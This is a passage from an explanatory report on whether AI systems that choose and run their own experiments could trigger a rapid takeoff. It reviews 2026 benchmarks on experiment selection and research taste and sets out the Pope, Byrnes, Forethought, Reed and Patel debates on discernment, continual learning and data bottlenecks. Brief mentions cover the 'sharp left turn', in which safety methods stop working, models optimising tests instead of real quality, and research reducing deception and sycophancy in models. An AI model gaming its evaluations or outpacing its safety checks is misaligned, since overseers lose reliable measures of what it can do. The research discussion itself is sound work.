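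Choosing which proposals to test for real made a large difference. Three times during training, Lin and colleagues ran about 30 of the proposals that the predictor rated highest and added the results to the predictor's records. When they ran randomly chosen proposals instead, the average improvement fell from 0.017 to 0.011. Checking the highest ratings is most useful because training makes the model propose highly rated changes more often, so a mistaken high rating does the most damage.

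Without new results, the predictor became less accurate. Early in training it put 72% of pairs of proposals in the right order, but by the end it managed only 37%, which is worse than chance. It had overrated one harmful change to NanoChat, and the share of NanoChat proposals that included this change grew from about 30% to 79%. In the full method, Lin and colleagues ran seven proposals with the change. Five made the model worse, the predictor revised its estimate, and the share fell to 8%.

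### Measuring with a flawed simulator

A system can choose informative experiments and still draw the wrong conclusion if its model of the world is wrong. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested this with a standard laboratory problem. An agent must estimate how well a plate of unknown material conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how fast it loses heat to the air. The agent sees the results of one heating experiment, can design four more, and fits a simulator to the measurements. For each property, it gives a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

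In some tasks the simulator leaves out something important, such as a glued joint inside the plate or a conductivity that changes with temperature. The "real" plate is a more detailed simulation, so Weston and colleagues know the exact answers.

When the simulator was missing physics, the ranges from Claude Fable 5.2 contained the true value 99% of the time and those from GPT-6 Astra 94%. The figure was 62% for Opus 5.5 at its default setting and between 20% and 38% for the open-weight models. Opus still predicted the outcome of a further experiment correctly in every one of these runs, so a test of its predictions alone would not have shown how often its ranges were wrong.

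One example shows how the choice of experiments led to these errors. The plate conducted heat better as it got hotter, but the simulator assumed a constant conductivity, and the task asked for the value at room temperature. Opus heated the plate strongly in every experiment and estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.80 to 1.75. Astra also ran some experiments at lower power, which kept the plate close to room temperature, where the simulator was nearly right, and it correctly estimated 0.70. Across all the tasks where the simulator left out some physics, Astra cut the heating power to half or less in 70% of runs, and Opus did so in 8%.

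Kirstine Smith's warning about wrong models applies here too. Astra did well by looking for conditions in which its simulator could be trusted.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran a gentle experiment in 42% of runs, but usually based its final answer on data that the simulator couldn't fit. Weston and colleagues also told three Claude models to find conditions where the simulator is accurate and rely on data from those conditions. The typical error fell by more than half for Opus and Sonnet, but the models also narrowed their ranges, so the ranges contained the true value hardly more often than before. Telling the models to widen their ranges had no effect.

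Opus largely solved the problem when it reasoned for longer. At its highest reasoning setting, 93% of its ranges were right. It ran gentle experiments in only 18% of runs and mostly worked out which of its existing data to trust instead. It also wrote about 23 times as much text per task as Astra did at its default setting. An agent can therefore reach a similar final score by choosing better experiments or by analysing ordinary ones better, and evaluators need the record of what it did to tell which.

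In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, players have to work out each game's rules by acting, so many of their moves are experiments. The benchmark's organisers had expected AI to keep needing far more exploration than people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra has now matched and surpassed people on the benchmark's measure of how few actions a player needs. The same ambiguity affects this result, because the measure doesn't separate choosing informative moves from learning a lot from each move, or from playing efficiently once the rules are clear.

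### Judging ideas before anyone tests them

Models do worse when they have to judge ideas without any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking which of each pair was better. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

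Someone guessing at random on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%, so the difference between Fable 5 and the newer models could be luck and doesn't show that models are getting worse. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to the end of 2025, then compared them with papers that people in the same fields published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions that a field was pursuing, but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. When experts rated the proposals without knowing which came from AI, the AI proposals fell furthest behind on chance of success. This comparison favours people, because a published paper usually describes an idea that has already worked, and many human ideas fail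 in testing and are never published.

Agents have done much better on problems where they could measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents try to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

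These results are compatible. An agent that can measure every attempt doesn't need to recognise a good idea in advance, since it can try many and keep whichever works. This advantage comes more from throughput than from taste, and it disappears when each attempt is expensive or nobody can score the outcome. *rTaste* (2026) tests judgment more directly, by checking it against results instead of opinions. Agents propose five inexpensive experiments whose outcomes shouldn't be obvious beforehand, and all five are then run.

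### Physical laboratories

Robots were choosing experiments long before language models could. Adam, a robot that ran yeast experiments, cut costs a hundredfold compared with random choice, but only threefold compared with always running the cheapest experiment next. The cheapest-first rule alone therefore cut costs about 33-fold compared with random choice. A laboratory that reports only its system's advantage over random choice can make the system look much better at choosing experiments than it is.

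The dye-reaction agent that Liu and colleagues tested only halved the number of measurements, but this doesn't mean that Adam chose experiments better, because cost and number of experiments are different measures. Liu's agent also had much less room to improve on chance, because measuring everything would take only 28 measurements.

GPT-5's work with Ginkgo's robots did not include a comparison in which a person, a standard optimisation program or a random-number generator chose the mixtures for the same robots over the same number of rounds.

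A better test would keep the robots, ingredients and budget the same and change only who or what picks the experiments, as Jaffe and Sherburn did for AI research. This would be expensive because each additional person or system tested would need its own experiments. Replaying stored data, as Liu and colleagues did, is cheaper, but it only works when someone has already measured every option.

### Gains and comparisons

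The gains below have no common scale, and in most cases the people who built the system also measured its success.

| System | What it chose | Compared with | Gain | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, in tests by Jaffe and Sherburn | AI experiments that another model ran | Best human expert on each task | Same score with 2.3 times less computing time | The benchmark's developers, on hidden test data |
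| *AutoTrainess* with GPT-5.4 | Data and training runs | GPT-5.4 with only a command line | 26.9 points against 23.2 | Its developers, on public benchmarks |
| The agent of Atreja and colleagues | Which logged problems to train on | Training on clean problems only | 72.2% against 71.2% | The company that built it |
| The predictor of Wang and colleagues | 3 of 16 proposed experiments | The same model without past records | 58% less lost by missing the best proposal | Its developers, against real runs |
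| The trained model of Lin and colleagues | Changes to model design and training | GPT-6 Sol with 300 past records | Average improvement of 0.017 bits per byte against 0.006 | Its developers, with real runs |
| The agent of Wei and colleagues | Which ideas to test, and small pilots | Best earlier research agent | 0.674 against 0.596 | A language model, using a fixed marking scheme |
| GPT-6 Astra, in tests by Weston and colleagues | Simulated heating experiments | Claude Opus 5.5 at its default setting | 94% of ranges correct against 62% | Scientists at a US national laboratory, against exact values |
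| Adam | Yeast growth experiments | Random choice; cheapest experiment first | A hundredth of the cost; a third of the cost | Its builders |
| The chemistry agent of Liu and colleagues | Order of measurements | Random order | Best reaction after about 7 measurements against 14.5 | Its developers, replaying stored data |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo's robots | Recipes for making a protein | Previous record | $422 per gram against $698 | OpenAI and Ginkgo |

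## The argument that self-directed data collection is a threshold

Some people who worry about AI expect a "sharp left turn", in which a system suddenly becomes capable in many fields at once and the methods that kept it safe stop working. They often argue from human evolution. Evolution took millions of years to produce the human brain, and people then went from hunting and gathering to landing on the Moon very quickly by evolution's standards.

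In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope argued that the jump in human capabilities had a cause that AI development doesn't share. What an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. By Pope's conservative estimate, a human brain updates itself about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution changes the genes once. When people began to teach their children, some of that learning survived. Even if only a ten-thousandth of it did, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

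AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into one large model instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them, so Pope doesn't think reducing waste could give them a billionfold gain.

Pope still thought that a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid acceleration in what AI can do, could happen in two ways. AI systems could do AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. Or they could seek out new training data that give them useful abilities. His example is a system that tries to get better at bioengineering, sets up a very fast cycle of gathering and analysing biological data, and outpaces human scientists.

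Pope expected a smaller jump than human culture produced, because neither process would create a learner many orders of magnitude faster than any before it. He also expected the jump to be narrower. In his view, people became good at so many things by collecting knowledge about them over many generations, so an AI would need new data from each field to master it. The bioengineering system would get better at biology but stay about as good as before at, say, military strategy.

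Pope didn't call data collection a threshold. To argue that it is one, you need four claims:

1. New data is what limits the system.
2. Choosing data well yields much more per experiment.
3. What the system learns accumulates and improves its later choices.
4. The ability arrives quickly, and not by small steps.

If data is the limit, choosing it well gains a lot, and the system retains what it learns, then better choices bring better data, which lead to better choices. The system would get further and further ahead of everyone who collects data in the ordinary way. But if choosing well gains little, the system just runs many experiments, and if it retains nothing, every project starts from scratch. An ability that grows slowly could still matter enormously, but there would be no obvious point at which developers should start treating the system differently.

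### Evidence and discernment

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, makes the best case that choosing well matters. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he divides progress into generation, selection and open-ended accumulation. Scientists come up with ideas, keep the ones that hold up and build further ideas on those. Evolution does the same with mutations. An AI that only generates ideas can be very useful while people do the selecting, but without them it produces a lot of nonsense. Byrnes thinks that an AI that does all three could go arbitrarily far beyond human knowledge.

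Byrnes then distinguishes two ways of selecting ideas. New evidence can show that an idea is wrong, but sometimes a person can tell just by thinking, because the idea is implausible, contradicts itself or doesn't fit with what they already know. He calls this ability discernment. Evolution has plenty of evidence but no discernment, so it needs an extraordinary amount of trial and error. Most research needs both new evidence and discernment, though mathematicians working on paper use discernment with hardly any new evidence.

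Byrnes argues that Pope leaves out discernment. He reads Pope as claiming that you could measure how far an AI had gone beyond human knowledge by counting its new laboratory datasets and adding up the computation in its training runs, which Byrnes calls "complete nonsense". He writes that evidence is the fuel but discernment is "the engine and steering wheel", because nobody can work out which evidence would be useful, how to collect it or what it means without some understanding of the subject.

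Suppose one laboratory runs 100 experiments a week and learns something from one in 50, while another runs 20 and learns something from one in five. The second laboratory gets four useful results a week and the first gets two, even though the first runs five times as many experiments. Of Oliver Sourbut's three factors, the number of experiments measures only throughput. Discernment contributes to the other two, exploration quality and modelling efficiency.

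This reading is a bit unfair to Pope, whose imaginary bioengineer both gathers and analyses its data. He wrote that an AI would struggle to master a new field without data from that field. Such data can be necessary even if most of the difficulty lies in deciding which to collect. But Byrnes is right about counting experiments, because an AI could become a much better researcher while running fewer of them, and anyone who tracked only the number would miss the improvement.

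Byrnes points to the history of science to show how much discernment is worth, since some researchers made far more lasting progress per measurement than others. Some of them needed no new measurements, because existing papers already contained data that nobody had analysed properly. He says this happens all the time in his own neuroscience research.

General relativity is an extreme case. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein had far too few observations to find the theory by looking for patterns in them. He couldn't have deduced its axioms either, since deduction starts from axioms. He had to guess at a hypothesis that would explain what physicists had seen, which philosophers call abduction. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks a language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions but could never have proposed them. If he is right, giving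 such a model an excellent laboratory wouldn't enable it to make discoveries like Einstein's. But one historical case is weak evidence for a claim about what a whole class of machines can't do.

Choosing experiments well may not gain very much. The mathematics of experimental design limits how much information a test can provide, and a yes-or-no test provides at most one bit. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, even the best model cut computing time by only a little over half, which is useful but hardly transforms research.

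But those limits apply only to a fixed set of possible experiments. A tester who thinks of wiring several components together isn't bound by them. People get ideas like that from understanding the subject, so the theorems don't rule out a much larger gain for a system that can invent new kinds of experiment. Nobody has measured such a gain in an AI system, and the models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested rarely did anything original.

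Byrnes also considers the cynical reply that fields which must rely on discernment, such as moral philosophy and macroeconomics, are the ones that make no progress. He grants that this has "a kernel of truth" but finds it far too strong. Results from Wang and colleagues give the reply some support, since their model predicted experiments much better with past records but hardly better with extra reasoning. But the model was ranking changes to well-known training methods, and Byrnes is mostly interested in ideas that nobody has had yet.

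### Telling good work from bad

In the discussion under his essay, Pope gave a condition for autonomous learning, meaning open-ended improvement without an outside party supplying new data or corrections. The system has to be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. It can then produce many outputs, score them, train on the best and repeat.

The standard example is AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with random weights and learned chess by playing against itself. Finding a good move is difficult, but a few lines of code can recognise checkmate without error, so AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed, each with a reliable result. Its play improved as it trained. Proof assistants such as Lean provide a similar check in mathematics by verifying every step of a proof. An AI can try thousands of doubtful proofs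 and keep only those that Lean accepts.

The judge has to be extremely accurate. Suppose a model writes 10,000 proofs, of which 100 are correct, and the judge accepts all the correct ones along with 1% of the wrong ones. It accepts 99 wrong proofs, so about half of the model's new training data is wrong. On a harder problem, where only one proof in 10,000 is correct, the same judge accepts about 100 wrong proofs for each correct one. The training data is therefore least reliable on the problems where the model has most to learn. Games and formal mathematics have perfect checkers, which helps to explain why self-improvement has worked so well there.

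Pope himself thinks that most important fields are unlike chess. He later wrote that the world would look extremely different if there were an easy way to tell which of two scientific theories or military strategies was better. In most fields the judge's scores eventually stop tracking real quality, and further training does no good. G-Zero's third round, with its short answers and odd phrasings, looks like an example.

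Biologists can't check their ideas with a proof checker like Lean, but they can run experiments. A system that can run experiments and collect the data itself can in principle keep learning in any field where ideas can be tested this way. Because experiments are slow and expensive, the system also needs good judgment about which few of its ideas to test.

Byrnes thinks that Pope's condition still underestimates people, because human discernment improves even without a source of right answers. Someone who spends years thinking about mathematics gets better at sensing which ideas are plausible and important, and people did this for centuries before proof assistants existed. AI systems have not yet matched this in the experiments on AI research described earlier. Without new results, the predictor that Lin and colleagues used became worse than chance. This wasn't quite a fair test of discernment,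 because their training favoured whatever the predictor overrated. But an AI that chose its own experiments would similarly tend to favour those that its own judgment overrated.

### Keeping what the system learns

A system that chooses good experiments won't accelerate unless it also builds on the results. In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that the AI models then publicly available lacked his triad "to any significant degree", mainly because the results of their selection didn't accumulate. A language model can identify a mistake in one conversation and repeat it in the next. A person who realises that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and whoever writes the next textbook can leave it out.

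In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes illustrates what he counts as real continual learning with a thought experiment in which a group of geniuses spends the equivalent of 100 years sealed in a data centre with only a virtual world. He expects they would develop whole new sciences and schools of philosophy. He doesn't think language models with fixed weights could do this, however much text they could keep in context.

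To explain why, Byrnes imagines a model whose training data contain no linear algebra, and whose developers then put several textbooks on the subject in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't build on the subject. A language model produces each word by passing its text through a fixed number of layers. Because each concept in linear algebra depends on several others, he thinks there are too few layers to work out the advanced ideas from scratch, and the model would have to start again at the next word with the same weights. A human student would also be lost at first, but after some weeks her brain would have changed and she would understand the textbooks.

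Critics reply that a model can write notes for itself. Once it has worked out what a matrix is, it can write a good explanation to read later instead of working the idea out again. Byrnes answers that the notes are just one more textbook. He says nobody has run the experiment, so both positions remain guesses.

People who build these systems disagree too. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, head of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel also expects a solution eventually, and in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he predicts that within a decade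 or two there will be billions of human-like AIs that can merge everything they learn. If that happens, all the copies could learn from an experiment run by one of them, which no human laboratory can do.

Byrnes's standard is probably higher than autonomous data collection requires. *Prosaic Continual Learning* defends the view that context and a good memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, partly because updating a working model tends to make it forget other things. A system that runs experiments mainly has to remember what it tried and what happened. Written records already do this fairly well, as they did for Wang and colleagues, so a system can improve its later choices without inventing a new science. It is much less clear whether the improvement would continue for years or fade once the system had used up the ideas it got from pretraining.

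### Whether the ability would arrive suddenly

Byrnes and another commenter argued about this under Pope's essay in 2023. Byrnes suggested that a fast takeoff could also happen if somebody made autonomous learning work stably in language models, or in something equally general. He doubted that the jump would be as gradual or narrow as Pope expected. AlphaZero was one of the first systems of its kind that worked at all, and it went from random to superhuman play in days. A method that worked for general systems wouldn't be tied to one field.

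The other commenter saw autonomous learning as one algorithmic advance among many. As long as developers have plenty of text, they may as well train on that. Autonomous learning could cause a sudden jump if the text ran short, nobody found a decent alternative for years, and then somebody found one that worked very well at once. By then developers would have a lot of computing power they couldn't use effectively, and they might quickly scale up a hundredfold. But the same could happen with any other big improvement in algorithms, and the commenter saw no special reason to expect a jump from this one. Developers had many ideas to try and would probably get poor versions working first.

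Byrnes replied by comparing two ways to spend a week coming up with a good AI experiment. You could read papers in random order, spending exactly one second on each word, or you could follow whatever seems promising and stop to think. The second approach would obviously be far more productive. The commenter agreed about people, but thought that developers who wanted good ideas from the AI systems of the time should still spend most of their computing power on ordinary training. The commenter also agreed that progress would be explosive if AI suddenly learned as efficiently as people do, given its larger memory and longer working life. The two disagreed about whether such an ability would come all at once.

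AlphaZero is weaker evidence for a sudden jump than it looks. Computers had been beating world champions at chess since 1997, so AlphaZero quickly passed through levels that other programs had reached years before. It also had a simulator in which a game takes almost no time. Ginkgo's protein reactions, by contrast, took 20 hours each, so a laboratory running 384 at once would need about six years to run a million.

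A third commenter made a similar point about AI research. Suppose a person takes a week to design a training run that has a 50% chance of success, and an AI takes an hour to design one with a 75% chance. If each run then takes three weeks, the AI achieves only about twice as many successes per day, even though it designs runs over a hundred times faster, because most of the time is spent waiting for results.

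Developments since 2023 mostly fit the view that this capability grows gradually. Several groups have built language models that set their own exercises, and the early versions worked for a while and then stalled or broke, much as the second commenter had predicted. In the tests by Jaffe and Sherburn, skill at choosing AI experiments rose from model to model without one big leap. But it has recently doubled about every three months, a 16-fold increase in a year if the trend continued. At that rate, a company that reviews its safety rules annually could still fall behind.

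A steady rise in ability can also produce sudden results. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, states that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie exactly on one line. Mathematicians had long known that the zeros lie less than 1/2 away from the line. Aaronson recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that AI had already tightened this bound to 3/8 before the full proof appeared in November 2026. Despite this large intermediate step, forecasters were still expecting the proof in 2035 only a week before it came, according to a post by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

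### What the results of 2026 changed

When Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that released models lacked the triad, he added that AI hadn't yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a contest in February 2026 in which AI models had a week to solve ten research-level problems. They solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

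Lean confirmed that every step of that proof was correct. But Lean can't determine which true statements are worth proving, so that judgment had to come from elsewhere. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge describes leading the work towards a combination of two very different ideas that he knew from a simpler setting. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." It therefore seems that Alpöge chose the direction and Claude worked out much of the proof.

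Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, takes the human guidance as a sign that current AI couldn't have done the work alone. That goes too far, because a successful collaboration doesn't show what either partner would have managed alone.

Byrnes had already explained in March 2026 why such results impress him less than others. He pointed out that an earlier mathematical system relied on Lean to check its proofs, whereas people invented mathematics without any such help. This objection may not fully apply to the Riemann proof. Alpöge writes that he and Claude discovered the proof and "also formalized the arguments", which leaves open how much they used Lean during the search. If Claude found the main argument in ordinary mathematical language and wrote it up in Lean later, it showed much of the discernment that Byrnes thought was missing.

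The proof also shows how a system can accumulate knowledge without changing its weights. Once Lean has accepted a lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one), a model can build on it in any later session without rechecking it. Laboratory results are never that reliable, because an instrument may be faulty or a sample contaminated.

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Experimental science only partly fits that description. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, Collins, a sociologist of science, recalls BACON, a program credited in the 1980s with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found the laws in figures that already fitted them, whereas astronomers in a real observatory would first have to decide which measurements to make and which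 to throw out as noise. Collins thinks that AI can make new discoveries in closed spaces such as games and mathematics, but that science also requires people to agree on what counts as data.

Automated laboratories have made some progress toward self-directed data collection. In its work with Ginkgo, GPT-5 spotted some unreliable data, but people had decided what the instruments would measure. The mathematical results of 2026 are weak evidence of how well a model would make that decision.

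Byrnes saw a gap in early 2025 but allowed that language models might have the full triad within a year, so the proofs of 2026 don't refute him even if they show that models now have it. He has since become more definite about the future. In March 2026 he wrote that a closed system of language models couldn't invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights. In June he said he regretted having written that language models would plateau. He now compares them to chess engines, which get better at chess every year and remain useless for everything else. On that view, he would be proved wrong if a group of language models, sealed in a data centre without help for a long time, developed a new field of knowledge. Proving an old conjecture, however famous, would not be the right test.

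## Whether data is what limits fast progress

The argument that self-directed data collection is a threshold assumes that an AI system is limited mainly by a lack of new data. If a system could work out nearly everything from the data it already has, learning to collect more would hardly matter. And if the main limit is computing power or the time experiments take, even a system that always picks the best experiment will spend most of its time waiting.

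### Three frames of a falling apple

The most extreme view is that a strong enough mind needs almost no data. Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. The stars begin to brighten and dim, transmitting a message. Physicists and cryptographers study it and work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein, who got more out of his evidence than other physicists did, wasted most of it. A superintelligence watching through a webcam, he writes, would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

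The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied that this is "wrong, or at least misleading". A rough calculation supports the reply. Three frames from a basic webcam contain about 22 million bits, enough to pick one theory out of an astronomical number, but almost all of those bits describe the apple, the lighting and the wall behind. Three positions give one value for the acceleration and no way to check that it stays constant, because a path with constant acceleration can pass through any three heights. Over a fall of one metre, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by less than a billionth of a metre, while one pixel covers about a millimetre. Both theories therefore predict the same three frames, so no viewer, however clever, could tell from them which theory is right.

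Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would consider relativity, and a mind might get that far by mathematics alone. To tell whether relativity was correct, it would still need an observation for which Newton's and Einstein's theories predict different results. Astronomers got one in 1919 by photographing stars close to the Sun during a total eclipse, which they had to wait for. A better reasoner may therefore need far fewer observations, but they have to be ones that distinguish between the competing theories, and it may have to collect them itself.

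### Quantity, quality and coverage

The fullest recent analysis is *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the world. The essay is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and progress accelerates with little growth in hardware.

A developer's data can fall short in quantity, quality or coverage. The developer may need more of the kind of data it already has, such as encyclopedia articles. It may need better data, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems. Or its data may not show a certain skill at all, such as operating factory machines.

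Forethought then divides future progress into three phases. In the first, AI reaches the level of human AI researchers, mostly through the kind of scaling developers do today. In the second, a software explosion happens inside a data centre. In the third, AI learns thousands of ordinary jobs.

Forethought thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the first phase. Developers have an enormous amount of code but few records of researchers deciding which experiment to run, so research taste is hard to train. If training a model on one research task does little to improve it at others, developers will have to build training data for most of the tasks.

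It treats data as less of a concern for the explosion itself. More data isn't necessary, because software progress means getting the same abilities from less computing and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Data quality is more of a problem. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its AI to learn from. This works only up to what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, the level of the best data that people can easily provide. Above that level, the AI has to make better examples itself, by thinking for a long time or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

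Coverage causes what Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's models understand the standard methods of AI research because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use them. If an AI invents a new method and writes a paper about it, current models will learn little from that single paper. An AI could therefore match human researchers at existing methods and then fall behind them as it invents new ones. It could generate many varied examples to train on, but this takes time and computing power.

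Forethought concludes that both problems would slow the explosion but not stop it from accelerating. For example, if the step from human level to somewhat above it would have taken 4 months and the next step, to superintelligence, 1 month, a data shortage that made each step take 50% longer would stretch them to 6 months and 1.5 months. The second step would still be four times as fast as the first. Forethought would be surprised if data made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

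### When a slowdown stops the acceleration

This conclusion holds only if the data shortage lengthens every step by the same percentage. If the shortage made the first step 1.5 times as long and the next one six times as long, each would take six months and progress wouldn't accelerate.

The delay might grow like this if an AI's own data became less reliable the further it got from anything people had checked. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a predictor of research results ended up worse than chance when nobody gave it new results. But a more capable AI would probably also learn better from few examples, which would shorten the delay. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

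The delay could also be a fixed length of time. Suppose three steps would take 4 months, 1 month and a quarter of a month, but each also needs three months of experiments that nobody can speed up. The steps then take 7, 4 and 3.25 months. Progress still accelerates, but no step can take less than three months. Forethought's percentages fit a data shortage that makes learning less efficient better than one that makes the learner wait.

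Another objection, from a reader of Forethought's essay, is that research taste goes out of date as a field advances, so researchers must keep renewing it from a small number of new results. If AI still learns much less from each result than people do, its taste may fall behind the work it is supposed to guide. An explosion might then be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people. Forethought expects AI to match a human research staff before then, because AI can run many copies and leave the hardest judgments to people for a while.

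### From a learning algorithm to a job

Forethought expects the last phase to be quick too. It thinks that by then AI will learn a new job from about as much data as a person needs, or less. If a thousand people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the AI would have about 300 years of experience in each. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

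The argument is that learning algorithms transfer between fields much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both games. The network design developed for text also works for images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved among hunters but can learn string theory. So an algorithm that an AI invents in a data centre should also work on a building site, especially if developers test it on some real jobs while developing it.

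These examples show that learning algorithms transfer, but in all of them the new field already had a supply of data or feedback. AlphaZero had the complete rules of Go and a reliable result at the end of every game, and it still had to play millions of them. A physicist who retrains as a doctor keeps the same brain but still needs years of medical training. A good learning algorithm reduces how much evidence a system needs from a new field, but the system still has to wait for that evidence.

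Four months of recordings would contain 300 years of work but could not follow any project for longer than four months. If a manager's decision takes two years to succeed or fail, no recording will show both the decision and the result. Recordings also show only what the workers chose to do, so, like the logs in Zanette's proof, they may leave out the alternatives that matter. Forethought's estimate looks plausible for bookkeeping or customer service, where people notice mistakes quickly, but far too short for running a company.

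Companies may also refuse to hand over their data. Forethought imagines a sandwich industry in which Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each make $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry's profits would rise from $3 to $9. If only two sold, profits would be $5, and the third company could demand the $4 that its data would add. An equal share of the $9 is only $3, so each company would rather hold out until the others have sold, and the deal may never happen. Forethought still expects companies in competitive industries to sell their data, because once one firm uses AI its rivals will struggle to keep up.

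### Feedback that only deployment supplies

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that the data needed for most tasks don't exist. Programming is an exception, he writes, because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other work, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing it step by step. He compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Learning a hundred times more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. Reed asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and suggests that most fields are in that position now.

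He doesn't think simulations can fill the gap. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. An AI sealed in a data centre would have to judge its progress by tests, and it could get better at the tests without getting better at the job. Even in programming, according to Reed, software maintainers would reject almost half of the changes that automatic graders accept on the SWE-bench benchmark.

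Some information doesn't exist until somebody acts. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them. Reed spends weeks planning his strategy for Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game, but the plan fails about five minutes in, once the other players start making their own moves. He expects AI to become good at most things through slow, expensive use in the real economy, and thinks policy may focus too much on what AI companies do in private.

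Reed is more convincing about work that depends on how other people react, such as selling, negotiating or governing, than about fields where a system can run the test itself. Testing whether a mixture makes more protein, for example, requires a laboratory but no customers. A commenter on *The great data integration schlep* argued that an AI that could run its own experiments with robots could develop prototypes without companies' private records, which is "potentially the whole game". If most fields lack the data, a system that can collect its own will have a large advantage over one that can't. Reed's essay is therefore a reason to take autonomous data collection more seriously, although he wrote it to calm fears of a sudden explosion.

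He also claims that AI gets good only at what it practises. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against the strong version of this claim, because the model needed no more moves than people to work out unfamiliar games. But a game responds immediately to every move, unlike most jobs.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel bases his case on how inefficiently models learn. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026), he estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is at least 50,000 times as much and perhaps close to a million. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if you count the teenager's whole life until then as practice, self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more.

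Making models bigger won't close a gap of this size. In a standard formula, a model's prediction error is

E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term and leave the last one unchanged. Patel calculates that such a model could reach the same error as today's with about a tenth of the data, when matching people would take a reduction of thousands or millions of times.

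Patel thinks most recent progress has come from more and better data, much of it from experts whom companies hire for one narrow skill after another. His evidence is that open models were only about four months behind the leading closed ones. A rival can copy data by querying a finished model, but it can't copy the developer's training tricks that way. He grants that inefficient learning may still be worthwhile, because once a model has learned a common task at enormous expense, every copy of it has the skill.

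Experts are scarce too. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that his work on defending models against hidden malicious instructions depends on a few people who are very good at attacking them (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*). Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, developers would need months of recordings, their first attempt would fail, and the delays would add up to years. According to Transformer, the two sides disagree mostly about timing. One expects the world to start changing within months of AI automating its own research, while the other expects it to take perhaps five years, perhaps 20 or more.

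### What recent progress shows

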